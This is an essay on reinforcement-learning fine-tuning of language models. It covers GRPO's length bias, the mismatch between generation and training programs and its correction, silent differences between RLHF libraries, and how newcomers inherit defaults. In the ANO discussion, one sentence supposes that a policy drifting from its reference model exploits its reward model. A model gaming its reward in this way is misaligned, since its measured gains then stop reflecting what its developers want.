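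Averaging over all tokens removes most of this effect, but a longer answer still increases the divisor. If the long wrong answer grows from 100 to 300 tokens, the group's total rises from 200 to 400, and the weight of every token in the loss halves. Only the constant divisor does not depend on what the policy writes.

### Code that departed from the formula

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared PPO's formula, which sums the token losses without dividing by length, with five implementations. Three were TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. The other two, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, were inspired by R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. According to the paper, all five implementations divided the loss by length, and the practice was older than GRPO.

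"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training" suggests that the practice of averaging the loss over each answer's length may have come from pretraining. In pretraining, developers pack text into blocks of a fixed length, so averaging over a block is the same as dividing by a constant. In reinforcement learning, answers differ in length, so the same line of code introduces a bias.

The yes-or-no verdict on each library leaves out differences in degree. verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page lists averaging over all tokens as the default, which still depends on length, but much less than averaging within each response.

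Loss averaging may partly explain why answers grew longer during training in SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero. Both used PPO, whose formula has no length bias, but their code introduced one through the averaging. This complicates the popular view that similar growth in R1-Zero's answers was a sign that the model was learning to reason more carefully.

### What the corrected loss changed

To test the correction, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions, once with standard GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but grew more slowly under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, with no loss of accuracy. Answer lengths differed similarly in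 runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

These comparisons are controlled, but Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, and neither pair of runs separates their effects. It drops both GRPO's division by length and its division by the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a question the policy solves one time in eight about 1.5 times the weight of one it solves half the time. Hard questions tend to need longer answers, so this weighting could also affect length.

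The paper's appendix also has data that fit the length-bias explanation poorly. Between DeepSeek's base model and R1-Zero, the average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and the average wrong answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, but the bias should lengthen wrong answers more. The comparison is rough because it leaves out answers that hit the length limit and because the questions R1-Zero still gets wrong are probably harder.

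Two other papers give further evidence of the bias. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) attributes longer answers on hard training questions to the same division by length. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with the loss averaged within each response, its wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones.

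But removing the bias doesn't overturn every result obtained with it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on correct answers only with training on wrong answers only, a comparison that length bias could easily distort. The paper repeated the experiment with the loss from Liu and colleagues, and the trends stayed the same.

The best-known number in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 for its 7-billion-parameter model Oat-Zero, comes from a much looser comparison with other groups' models. SimpleRL-Zero scored 26.7% and PRIME-Zero 16.7%. On the benchmark's 30 problems, those scores correspond to 13, 8 and 5 correct answers. The models differ in more than how they average the loss. PRIME-Zero led Oat-Zero by 83.8% to 80.0% on MATH500, another of the five benchmarks, but Oat-Zero was 3.4 points ahead on average across all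 five. Removing the usual prompt template from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B made a larger difference, raising its average from 26.5% to 38.2%.

*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a paper on reproducibility, nevertheless attributes these scores to loss averaging alone, with "no change to data, model, or algorithm". SimpleRL-Zero used PPO, so the algorithm did change. *Rollout Cards* also reports that Oat-Zero leads SimpleRL-Zero by 7.3 points and PRIME-Zero by 15.7 on AIME, but Liu and colleagues' table gives leads of 16.6 and 26.6. The figures in *Rollout Cards* probably come from misreading that table. Subtracting the other models' scores on Minerva, a different benchmark, from Oat-Zero's AIME score gives 15.7 for SimpleRL-Zero and 7.3 for PRIME-Zero, which are the same numbers with the models swapped.

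### Token averaging as the new default

According to Hugging Face, the DAPO paper objected to averaging within each response because it penalises long answers too little when models reason at length, which lowers the quality of the answers. Libraries quickly changed in response. TRL 0.14.0 still averaged within each response, but by April 2025 the documentation for its development version gave the formula that averages over all tokens. The documentation cites Liu and colleagues for dropping the division by response length, although the same page says that token averaging only reduces the length bias and that dividing by a constant would remove it.

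Pan dates TRL's default to August 2025, four months later. TRL has more than one loss that averages over tokens, so the August change may have replaced one of these losses with another. verl's documentation doesn't date its default. According to the documentation, all of verl's GRPO example scripts use token averaging, and the original method may be unstable for long reasoning.

TRL's default may not do what its name suggests on a small GPU. To save memory, users often split a batch into pieces and add up the gradients. According to a note in Hugging Face's index of papers, TRL then averages over the tokens in each piece rather than the whole batch. If each piece holds a single response, this is the same as averaging within each response, the method the default replaced.

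verl's instructions for Dr. GRPO list two settings, one for the constant divisor and one that turns off division by the standard deviation. Hugging Face's recipe for reproducing the paper selects the constant divisor but omits `scale_rewards=False`, which turns off the other division according to TRL's April 2025 documentation. Someone who copies the recipe may therefore be applying only one of Dr. GRPO's two changes.

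### One model in two programs

Libraries use programs such as vLLM or SGLang to generate answers faster, and train with others, such as FSDP or Megatron, that spread a model over many GPUs. The generation and training programs load the same weights, but they add up numbers in different orders and sometimes with different precision.

The order of additions matters because computers round. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 256 and 512 are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 256 gives 256 after rounding, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s together first, then adding the result to 256, gives 258. A language model does billions of additions for each token, and the small differences carry over from layer to layer.

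The resulting probabilities are usually almost equal, but not always. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) traces one sentence that Qwen3-8B wrote about a competition problem. After "The problem states", the generation program ranked "that" as the most likely continuation, while the training program, with the same weights, gave a 56% probability to a colon and a line break.

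When the generation program and the training program give the same token different probabilities, training becomes off-policy, meaning that the policy learns from answers that a different policy generated. REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO rely on how often each token is sampled. If the generation program gives a token a probability of 40% and the training program gives it 20%, the token appears twice as often as it should, which also doubles its total contribution to the policy update.

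PPO's probability ratio doesn't detect the mismatch between the generation and training programs. The training program usually recomputes the old probabilities, so it produces both the numerator and the denominator. At the first update the ratio is exactly 1, however much the two programs' probabilities differ.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the problem on 5 August, after measuring it with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. vLLM gave certain tokens a probability of 1 where FSDP gave them 0. The team suspected vLLM was the cause and changed it to report the probabilities it had actually sampled from and to compute its last layer more precisely. This helped, but a gap remained, according to their later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026).

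### Truncated importance sampling

Since the gap wouldn't go away, Yao and colleagues corrected for it. Importance sampling is the standard way to learn about one distribution from samples of another. It multiplies each sample's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities. For a token with probability p in the training program and q in the generation program, the truncated version uses the weight

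w = min( p/q, C )

and multiplies the token's usual PPO gradient by w. The trainer treats w as a fixed number and doesn't differentiate it. With Hugging Face's example cap of 2, three tokens could get these weights:

| q, generation | p, training | Exact ratio | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 | 2 |

The 40% token has the right influence because it appears twice as often as it should and counts half as much each time. Without the cap, the token in the last row would count 20 times, which would also give it the right influence on average. But it appears in only one sample out of a hundred, and that sample would dominate its batch. The cap prevents this but introduces a bias, giving the token the influence of a 2% token instead of a 20% one.

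*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in experiments with a mixture-of-experts model, exact, uncapped correction raised the theoretical limit on gradient noise more than twentyfold compared with no correction. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model selects, so these models have the largest disagreements between training and inference.

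The same paper criticises the fixed cap because its bias falls mostly on tokens the model is unsure about. Suppose the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of 4. If the training program gives the token 10%, the ratio is 3.7 and the cap cuts it to 2. If it gives the token 90%, the ratio is only 1.3 and the cap does nothing. The paper's alternative tightens the cap as the model becomes more confident, and it had the best average score across five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models tested.

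TRL can also apply one weight to a whole answer by multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. Hugging Face explains that this version is unbiased before truncation, while per-token weighting is less noisy. The same cap affects the two versions very differently. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.001, the product is about 2.7, which exceeds a cap of 2 even though each token's ratio is well below it.

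### How much the mismatch matters

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* provides the strongest evidence because it removes the mismatch and changes nothing else. It introduces VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities match FSDP's to the last bit, and compares it with vLLM. With REINFORCE and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME score from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534.

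With GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the reward stayed near 0.93 under VeXact. Under vLLM it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, recovered somewhat, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. The usual estimates of KL divergence between the old and new policy looked normal for the first 700 steps, so monitoring them would have given no warning.

The researchers also tried to fix this by putting the generation program's probabilities into PPO's ratio, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. Their explanation is that the optimiser improves the model as the training program computes it, and some of that improvement is lost when the generation program runs the new weights. In a small check on school mathematics, 17.3% of tokens moved in the opposite direction to their advantage after an update, compared with none when using VeXact. The paper reports that a combination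 of existing corrections can come close to the exact runs.

These collapses can occur with less extreme disagreements than Yao and colleagues first reported. Both papers give a maximum gap of about 1.0, but in different units. Yao and colleagues measured probabilities, where a gap of 1.0 means a token is certain in one program and impossible in the other. In the VeXact study's GRPO run, the gap is in log-probability, so one program assigns the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other does.

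Yao and colleagues' lecture includes milder cases, such as a half-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where the largest gap in probability was about 0.4. The correction clearly helped the 32-billion-parameter model on competition problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the gaps were smaller, it did no harm but didn't always help. They think the mismatch may be negligible for PPO on school mathematics, even at 32 billion parameters. They also found that longer answers tend to have larger maximum gaps. A newcomer who trains a small model on short answers for a few hundred steps may therefore never notice a problem, while someone who uses the same settings for long reasoning may see training collapse and blame the learning rate.

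Pan found 48 discussions since January 2025 in which users of seven frameworks reported a training failure. Users named this mismatch as the cause in 12 of them, more often than any other, and described a collapse without naming a cause in 23.

The libraries have mostly adopted the correction. TRL applies truncated importance sampling by default when the user turns on vLLM, and six of Pan's seven frameworks offer it. In October 2025, verl replaced its first version with new settings based partly on Liu, Li and Fu's *When Speed Kills Stability* (2025), according to verl's *Rollout Importance Sampling* (2025). Other researchers address the cause. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) runs both programs in FP16, which rounds more finely than bfloat16, and another method makes both programs select the same experts.

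When a paper reports "GRPO in TRL", readers can't tell whether the experiments used vLLM or whether that version of TRL corrected for it. In version 0.14.0, a single setting turned on vLLM, and the documentation described it only as a way to speed up training.

### Silent differences between TRL, verl and OpenRLHF

Masters and colleagues looked for such differences more widely by auditing 50 repositories for training and evaluating models. None reported the number of failed attempts alongside its main result. TRL, verl and OpenRLHF were among the 31 that dropped failures without a visible count.

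The three libraries also handle failures differently. TRL leaves a missing reward out of the total. OpenRLHF records no reward when a request to a remote reward model fails. One of verl's reward components scores an answer 0 when checking it takes too long. If all four answers in a group are correct but one check times out, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. GRPO then gives the answer whose check timed out an advantage of −1.73, which trains the policy to avoid a correct answer.

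*Rollout Cards* also claims that three choices made by DAPO have "silently different" defaults in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. For one of these, loss averaging, the claim is out of date for TRL and verl, which both average over tokens by default. Masters and colleagues are right that the name GRPO doesn't identify a specific loss. TRL's configuration offers four ways of averaging, and a separate setting controls whether the probability ratio applies to tokens or whole answers.

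Even the version of the generation engine can affect training. Masters and colleagues cite a report from OpenRLHF's issue tracker in which runs with the same random seed had different reward curves under vLLM 0.8.1 and 0.8.3.

In their most striking case, the generation and training programs used different text. In a conversation with several turns, the trainer keeps a mask that marks which tokens the model wrote, so that it doesn't train on user messages or tool output. In a verl run with GRPO and Qwen3-4B, the training side converted the conversation to tokens and inserted empty reasoning blocks into the model's turns that were missing from the generation program's version. The extra blocks shifted the mask by tens of tokens in conversations of about 40,000 tokens. Six other users reproduced the problem.

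Truncated importance sampling can't repair this, because it compares two probabilities for the same token in the same context, and here the two programs were processing different texts. verl checks for this mismatch separately with `tokenization_sanity_check_mode`.

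## Whether newcomers left the defaults unexamined

Researchers uncovered the problems with λ, β and loss averaging by changing settings that other people had left alone. It is tempting to conclude that newcomers' research rests on defaults nobody examined. For this to be true of a paper, four things must hold:

- The library shipped the setting.
- The researchers kept it.
- Their paper gives no reason for it and tries no alternative.
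- The paper's conclusion depends on it.

Because all four must hold at once, the complaint may apply to few papers even if unexplained defaults are widespread. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of newcomers' papers keep a certain default, that 80% of those leave it unexplained, and that the conclusion depends on it in 20% of the papers that leave it unexplained. Then 64% of newcomers' papers would contain an unexplained default, but only about 13% would have a conclusion that depends on it. Counting papers with copied settings can therefore overstate the problem.

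Libraries did ship the settings in question, but the values depend on the version. TRL's GRPO trainer started with a default β of 0.04 and now uses 0, and the default learning rate of its PPO trainer fell from 1.41e-5 to 3e-6. Two papers that both keep "the TRL default" can therefore train with different values.

### What three million downloads measure

When Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 in March 2026, it compared the library's monthly downloads and GitHub stars (bookmarks by GitHub users) with those of other tools:

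| Library | Downloads a month | Stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TRL | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| torchtune | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| verl | 101,600 | 20,200 |
| LLaMA-Factory | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| OpenRLHF | 3,600 | 9,200 |

Download and star counts can't both measure popularity among researchers. TRL has about 830 times as many downloads as OpenRLHF but less than twice as many stars. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times TRL's stars but less than a hundredth of its downloads.

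Download counts don't show how many people use a library, because the counter goes up every time a machine fetches the package. Automated tests may reinstall a library after every code change, and a rented GPU often starts from a blank disk. A five-person laboratory that starts 100 fresh machines a day adds 3,000 downloads a month, while a researcher who copies the source code from GitHub adds none. Download counts also don't show which trainer people use, and someone who installs TRL only for supervised fine-tuning never comes across a clip range or a KL penalty.

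The tools built on TRL are better evidence of its reach. According to Hugging Face, Unsloth and Axolotl have thousands of users between them, and LLaMA-Factory also runs its PPO training through TRL. People who use these tools can get a TRL default without having chosen TRL. So the defaults reached at least thousands of people, but it is unknown how many of them write research papers.

Hugging Face knows that its design choices go out of date. It writes that strong assumptions in this field "have a short half-life", and that code built around PPO's learned reward model would have become obsolete twice, first with DPO and then with GRPO. It also describes one of its own mistakes, a general "Judge" component that was meant to unify the different ways of evaluating a model's output but that hardly anyone used. TRL's developers now write each trainer separately, even if that means repeating code.

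These assumptions about the structure of the software became outdated sooner than some of the numerical defaults. PPO's clip range of 0.2 and λ of 0.95 stayed the same through the rewrite of the trainer and the arrival of DPO and GRPO. Such numbers may persist partly because changing a default can break other people's products, which gives maintainers a reason to leave it alone, although Hugging Face did change β and the loss averaging for GRPO.

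Hugging Face also plans to have TRL print advice during training. In one sample warning, the "clip ratio" was outside 0.8 to 1.2 in 43% of updates, and the suggested fix is a lower learning rate. Those bounds correspond to the old clip range of 0.2. If they stay fixed, a beginner who deliberately raises the upper limit to 1.28, as ByteDance did, may get a warning.

### What newcomers learn from courses and guides

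Lambert, one of TRL's authors, teaches a course on RLHF. In *Lecture 4*, on implementation, Lambert calls TRL the best starting point for beginners but doesn't teach its settings as given. Lambert warns on the slide with PPO settings that its ranges are "not universal defaults", and some of them exclude TRL's values. For example, the lecture puts the value coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0, while TRL uses 0.1.

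The lecture also teaches loss averaging as a choice. Students apply three ways of averaging to answers of 5 and 10 tokens and see that one of them gives each token in the short answer twice the weight of a token in the long one. On another slide, Lambert lists a clip fraction of 0% as unhealthy, which is what students will see if they run TRL's quick-start PPO command, because it makes only one update per batch. The course therefore gives students reasons to question the library it recommends.

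Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a PPO script for TRL and a table of what goes wrong when each setting is too high or too low. So the book does discuss the settings, but some of its explanations are wrong. A comment in the script describes reward whitening as normalising advantages, which is a different operation. The DPO chapter says that a large β makes the policy move aggressively and a small one keeps it close to the reference model. A reader who lowers β to keep the policy close will usually move it further away.

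The script is also out of date and almost certainly needs an old release of TRL. It sets `init_kl_coef` and `target_kl`, which belonged to the adaptive KL controller that Hugging Face removed after version 0.11.4. It also imports the PPO trainer from TRL's main package, but version 1.0 has it in the experimental part. A beginner who installs an old release to make the script run gets the old defaults too.

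*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) is a tutorial for statisticians entering the field. It treats raters as noisy and different from one another, and it explains that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Its running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries that records who each rater was. Its readers are unlikely to take the Bradley-Terry model for granted. However, its demonstration of PPO and DPO is built on TRL and uses TRL's defaults for any training setting it doesn't change, so a newcomer who examines the Bradley-Terry model closely may never notice those defaults.

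### What three papers from 2026 kept

People don't necessarily do what they learn, so evidence of uptake has to come from research papers. Three papers from 2026 used TRL in different ways. They aren't a random sample, so they can't show how common any practice is.

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text. In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement for PPO's clipping. They tested it mainly on video games and simulated robots, and also on Reddit summaries. *TRE* (2026) proposes a way to make policies explore more and uses TRL only to train reward models.

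The table compares the PPO settings in these papers with TRL's defaults, Lambert's lecture and Roitman's guide. Dashes mark values left out of the comparison.

| Setting | TRL 0.11.4 | TRL, current | Lecture | Guide | Small models | ANO, summaries | TRE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | – | 1 |
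| Value coefficient | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 | 2–6 | 4 | – | 4 | – |
| Learning rate | 1.41e-5 | 3e-6 | 1e-6 to 5e-6 | 1.5e-6 | 5e-6 | 3e-6 | 1e-6 |
| KL penalty | adaptive, target 6 | β 0.05 | β 0.01–0.1 | adaptive, target 6 | adaptive, target 6 | β 0.05 | – |
| Batch size | 128 | 8 per GPU | 256–1,024 | 128 | 32 | 64 | 512 |

Everyone changed the learning rate or the batch size from the old defaults but mostly kept the clip range and λ. The KL penalty shows which generation of TRL the settings come from. Haque and colleagues used the adaptive controller with a target of 6 almost two years after TRL had dropped it. The ANO experiment uses TRL's current default β and learning rate. It also generated exactly 53 tokens per summary for its evaluation, TRL's current default.

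The λ and learning rate in *TRE* match verl's defaults, so its λ of 1 may differ from another library's default without being an independent choice. *TRE* limits dialogue answers to 1,024 tokens, giving the reason that its reward model was trained on texts of about that length. This limit may also stem from a default, since TRL's reward trainer removed longer entries unless the user changed the setting.

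To find out how often newcomers left the defaults unexamined, researchers would have to sample papers at random, record the library version and settings, and decide beforehand what counts as a reason for a setting, including whether "we follow the standard setup" does. With 200 papers, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points. They would also need a definition of a newcomer, such as a team with no earlier RLHF paper, and a comparison group of experienced teams. Asking authors where they learned the method, for instance in an alignment course such as ARENA, would help trace where the settings came from.

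### Whether the conclusions depended on the settings

Haque and colleagues explain that they kept the training settings the same so that differences between runs would reflect the model and the text. They also say training stayed stable across the learning rates and clip ranges they tested, but they give no results for those tests. Stable training doesn't guarantee that other settings would have led to the same conclusions.

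Their main conclusion is that PPO helps a small model only if the model is already fluent and the reward is informative. They measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and put the threshold at about 20. All five reward gains above 0.2 came from models below that threshold, although three other models below it gained nothing. The smallest model, with perplexities from 51 to 115, didn't improve on any of the three kinds of text.

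But PPO hardly changed the smallest model. On children's stories, its perplexity went from 51.4 to 51.2 and its reward fell by 0.08. A weak model may give PPO nothing to learn from, or a learning rate of 5e-6 may have been too low to change this model in 250 steps, particularly as the researchers trained only a small adapter. They gave larger models larger adapters, so model size wasn't the only thing that varied. Testing a second learning rate would help separate these explanations.

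The paper also credits the KL target of 6 with much of the control over training. This is doubtful because the runs covered only 250 steps of 32 answers each, or 8,000 answers in total. If the researchers kept TRL's usual horizon of 10,000 answers, the controller could have lowered β by at most 15% or raised it by at most 17% over the whole run. In that case, almost any target would have given similar results, and the starting value of β mattered far more.

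Some later accounts also appear to have changed what the target measures. In OpenAI's 2019 project, 6 was the divergence summed over an answer of 24 tokens. Haque and colleagues describe it as an average per token, and Roitman gives 3 to 8 as a typical average across tokens. An average of 6 per token would mean that the policy typically assigns the tokens it writes about 400 times the probability that the reference model does. Such a policy would almost certainly be broken.

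The same paper shows how closely people examine a library when something goes wrong. When the team passed a fine-tuned adapter to the PPO trainer, it silently marked the adapter's weights as not trainable. The run finished normally, but the reward didn't change at all. A less careful team could have reported this as evidence that PPO doesn't work on small models. The researchers found the fault and fixed it by merging the adapter into the model and attaching a new one.

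In Zhang and colleagues' paper, the same team tuned PPO in one half of the work and not in the other. For the games and robots, they tried three clip ranges for PPO and ran each with five random seeds. PPO did best on the games at 0.1, not at 0.2. For the summaries, they ran PPO once, with a clip range of 0.2, and describe the settings as "the standard TRL TL;DR setup". (TL;DR is the Reddit dataset.)

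An AI judge scored PPO's summaries 6.76 out of 10 and ANO's 7.58. PPO had also moved further from the reference model, with a KL divergence of 54.0, compared with 39.5 for ANO. The paper concludes that ANO is better in both quality and stability. However, a policy that moves further has more opportunity to exploit its reward model, so PPO's lower score could come from its greater distance from the reference model.

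The researchers could test this without another training run if they saved intermediate versions of the PPO model. Late in training, PPO's divergence grew by about 4.8 per 100,000 answers. At that rate, it would have passed 39.5 about 300,000 answers before the end of the million-answer run. If the PPO model from that point writes summaries as good as ANO's, then ANO's advantage here is that it diverges more slowly, which a larger β or an earlier stop might also achieve. Zhang and colleagues call the result "suggestive" because they ran each configuration only once.

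In both papers, the conclusion may depend on an inherited setting, but nobody has shown that it does. The clearest case of a default changing a conclusion is still the comparison of PPO and GRPO by researchers at DeepSeek, who were not newcomers. They found that PPO did far worse than GRPO with λ set to 0.95, but almost as well with λ set to 1.

### How a new method gets into a library

Newcomers can only keep or reject the methods they find in a library, so it matters how methods get included. Pan counted 37 of 1,598 methods (2.3%) as included across seven frameworks: TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, NVIDIA's NeMo-RL, ROLL, slime and AReaL. Each framework has at least 2,000 GitHub stars and offers several reinforcement learning methods for language models. Pan found the 1,598 methods by screening 139,135 computer science records, 6,939 of which were papers on reinforcement learning and language models.

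By October 2026, seven of the 37 methods were in three or more frameworks. TRL's default of averaging the loss over all tokens is the only unconditional one. Over five quarters, the number of new methods per quarter rose from 72 to 386, but the number added to a framework within 180 days stayed between five and seven, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%.

Maintainers declined or redirected proposals for only 12 of the 1,561 methods that no framework included. Pan searched the frameworks' public discussions by link, title and method name and found no mention of about 95% of these methods. Of 28 proposed code changes, 17 were still open after a median of 196 days, and nobody with a record of approving code had replied to 13 of those. TRL's maintainers were stricter than the rest, declining or redirecting ten of the 18 proposals in their project.

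In a comparison of papers from 2025, 41% of those whose methods were included involved training a model with at least 30 billion parameters, compared with 10% of the others. The included methods were also more likely to change a coefficient, clip, mask or weight in an existing loss (29% against 9%). Code was published for 44% of the papers in each group. The comparison was small, with 31 included papers and 150 others, and it found only associations, so it doesn't show that testing on a large model helps a method get included.

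Reviewers paid more attention to the quality of the code than to evidence that a method works. Pan read the discussions of 88 code changes that maintainers accepted. People raised concerns about the design in 50 discussions and about tests or documentation in 39. They asked for training results in 17, and 26 included some. Maintainers may have run experiments privately, but a method's inclusion in a library doesn't mean that anyone there confirmed it improves training.

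Pan's study is less informative about the older defaults. It covers methods published since 2025, while the clip range of 0.2 and the λ of 0.95 entered TRL years earlier with its first PPO code. It also counts methods rather than the values of existing settings, and one person categorized the discussions. The study does make it less likely that newcomers lack alternatives because maintainers keep rejecting them, since in most cases nobody had publicly proposed the alternative.

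### Other reasons for keeping a default

There is good evidence that the libraries may only have passed on what the large laboratories had published. TRL added GSPO, the method behind Alibaba's Qwen3 models, three days after the paper appeared, and four other frameworks added it within a week. Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open models with at least 100 billion parameters. According to the reports, six of these models were trained with at least one of the 13 most widely included methods, and four without the KL penalty, which TRL also removed. But only four reports mention one of the seven frameworks, because most of these developers trained on their own systems. Pan warns that the overlap doesn't show who influenced whom.

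Settings that differ between OpenAI's work and the open-source libraries can help show which of the two a later study drew on. The 53 tokens in the ANO experiment come from Huang and colleagues' 2024 study, not OpenAI, so its settings came through the open-source reproduction. The 0.2 and the target of 6 in the small-model study could have come from either source, since OpenAI and the old TRL used the same numbers.

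Limited compute is a good explanation for why Zhang and colleagues left some defaults unexamined, but a poor one for Haque and colleagues. For their table of game results, Zhang and colleagues ran 15 configurations on 40 games with five seeds each, or 3,000 runs. They also did four runs with language models, at about 60 hours each. They tuned settings where doing so took little compute. Haque and colleagues needed only about 16 GPU-hours for all their experiments, so repeating every PPO run with a different learning rate would have taken less than a day on one GPU. They kept the settings fixed to make their 15 configurations comparable.

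Experienced researchers also kept defaults. Ziegler and colleagues took most of their PPO settings from OpenAI's Baselines library in 2019. Rafailov and colleagues barely tuned β, and Zheng and colleagues chose a λ of 0.9 because most earlier implementations used it. This weakens the complaint about newcomers in particular. Supporting it would require evidence that newcomers keep defaults more often than experienced researchers with similar computing budgets. Experienced researchers' habits may have had larger effects anyway, because other people copied their settings.

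### Exemplars and standardised packages

Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists learn helps explain how a setting can spread without anyone being careless. Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, argued in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that students learn a science mostly from exemplars, which are concrete problems with accepted solutions. A physics student works through the inclined plane and the pendulum and learns to treat new problems as similar to them. The student learns more from these exercises than from the stated laws, including habits that nobody has written down as rules. Kuhn thought science needed this kind of training, because a field that kept reopening its foundations would solve few problems.

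TRL's film-review demonstration and the Reddit summaries work in the same way. A newcomer gets the example to run, then replaces the parts relevant to their own question and leaves the other settings alone because the example worked with them. If this is what happens, people should keep the settings of the example they learned from, even after the library has changed or when their new task is very different. The KL target of 6 fits this prediction, because it appears in both a guide and a research paper from 2026.

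The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how cancer research turned to molecular biology in the 1980s. In papers from 1988 and 1992, she described a standardised package that combined the theory that certain genes cause cancer with standard techniques for working on DNA. Laboratories from different fields could adopt the package without mastering everything in it, and it gave them problems they could solve with their own staff and equipment.

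RLHF libraries offer a similar package. The theory is that a score can represent people's preferences, and the trainers let a small team apply it in a week. Fujimura's account predicts that newcomers will come from other fields, use the settings in the current release, and look inside the package mainly when it doesn't do what they need. The ANO team came from games and robotics and used TRL's current settings. Haque and colleagues looked inside when their adapter didn't train, and *RLSF* did so when it needed more than one reward per answer.

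TRL's change of β from 0.04 to 0 in 2025 can help distinguish between these explanations. If newcomers accept the software's defaults, β should drop to zero in papers that use TRL's GRPO trainer soon after the change. If they copy example scripts, 0.04 should persist for years. If they take their settings directly from the large laboratories, β should change at about the same time in papers that use other libraries. If researchers examine the setting, β should depend on the reward, whichever version of TRL they installed. Zero should then be more common for answers that a program can check, and a penalty more common for learned reward models.
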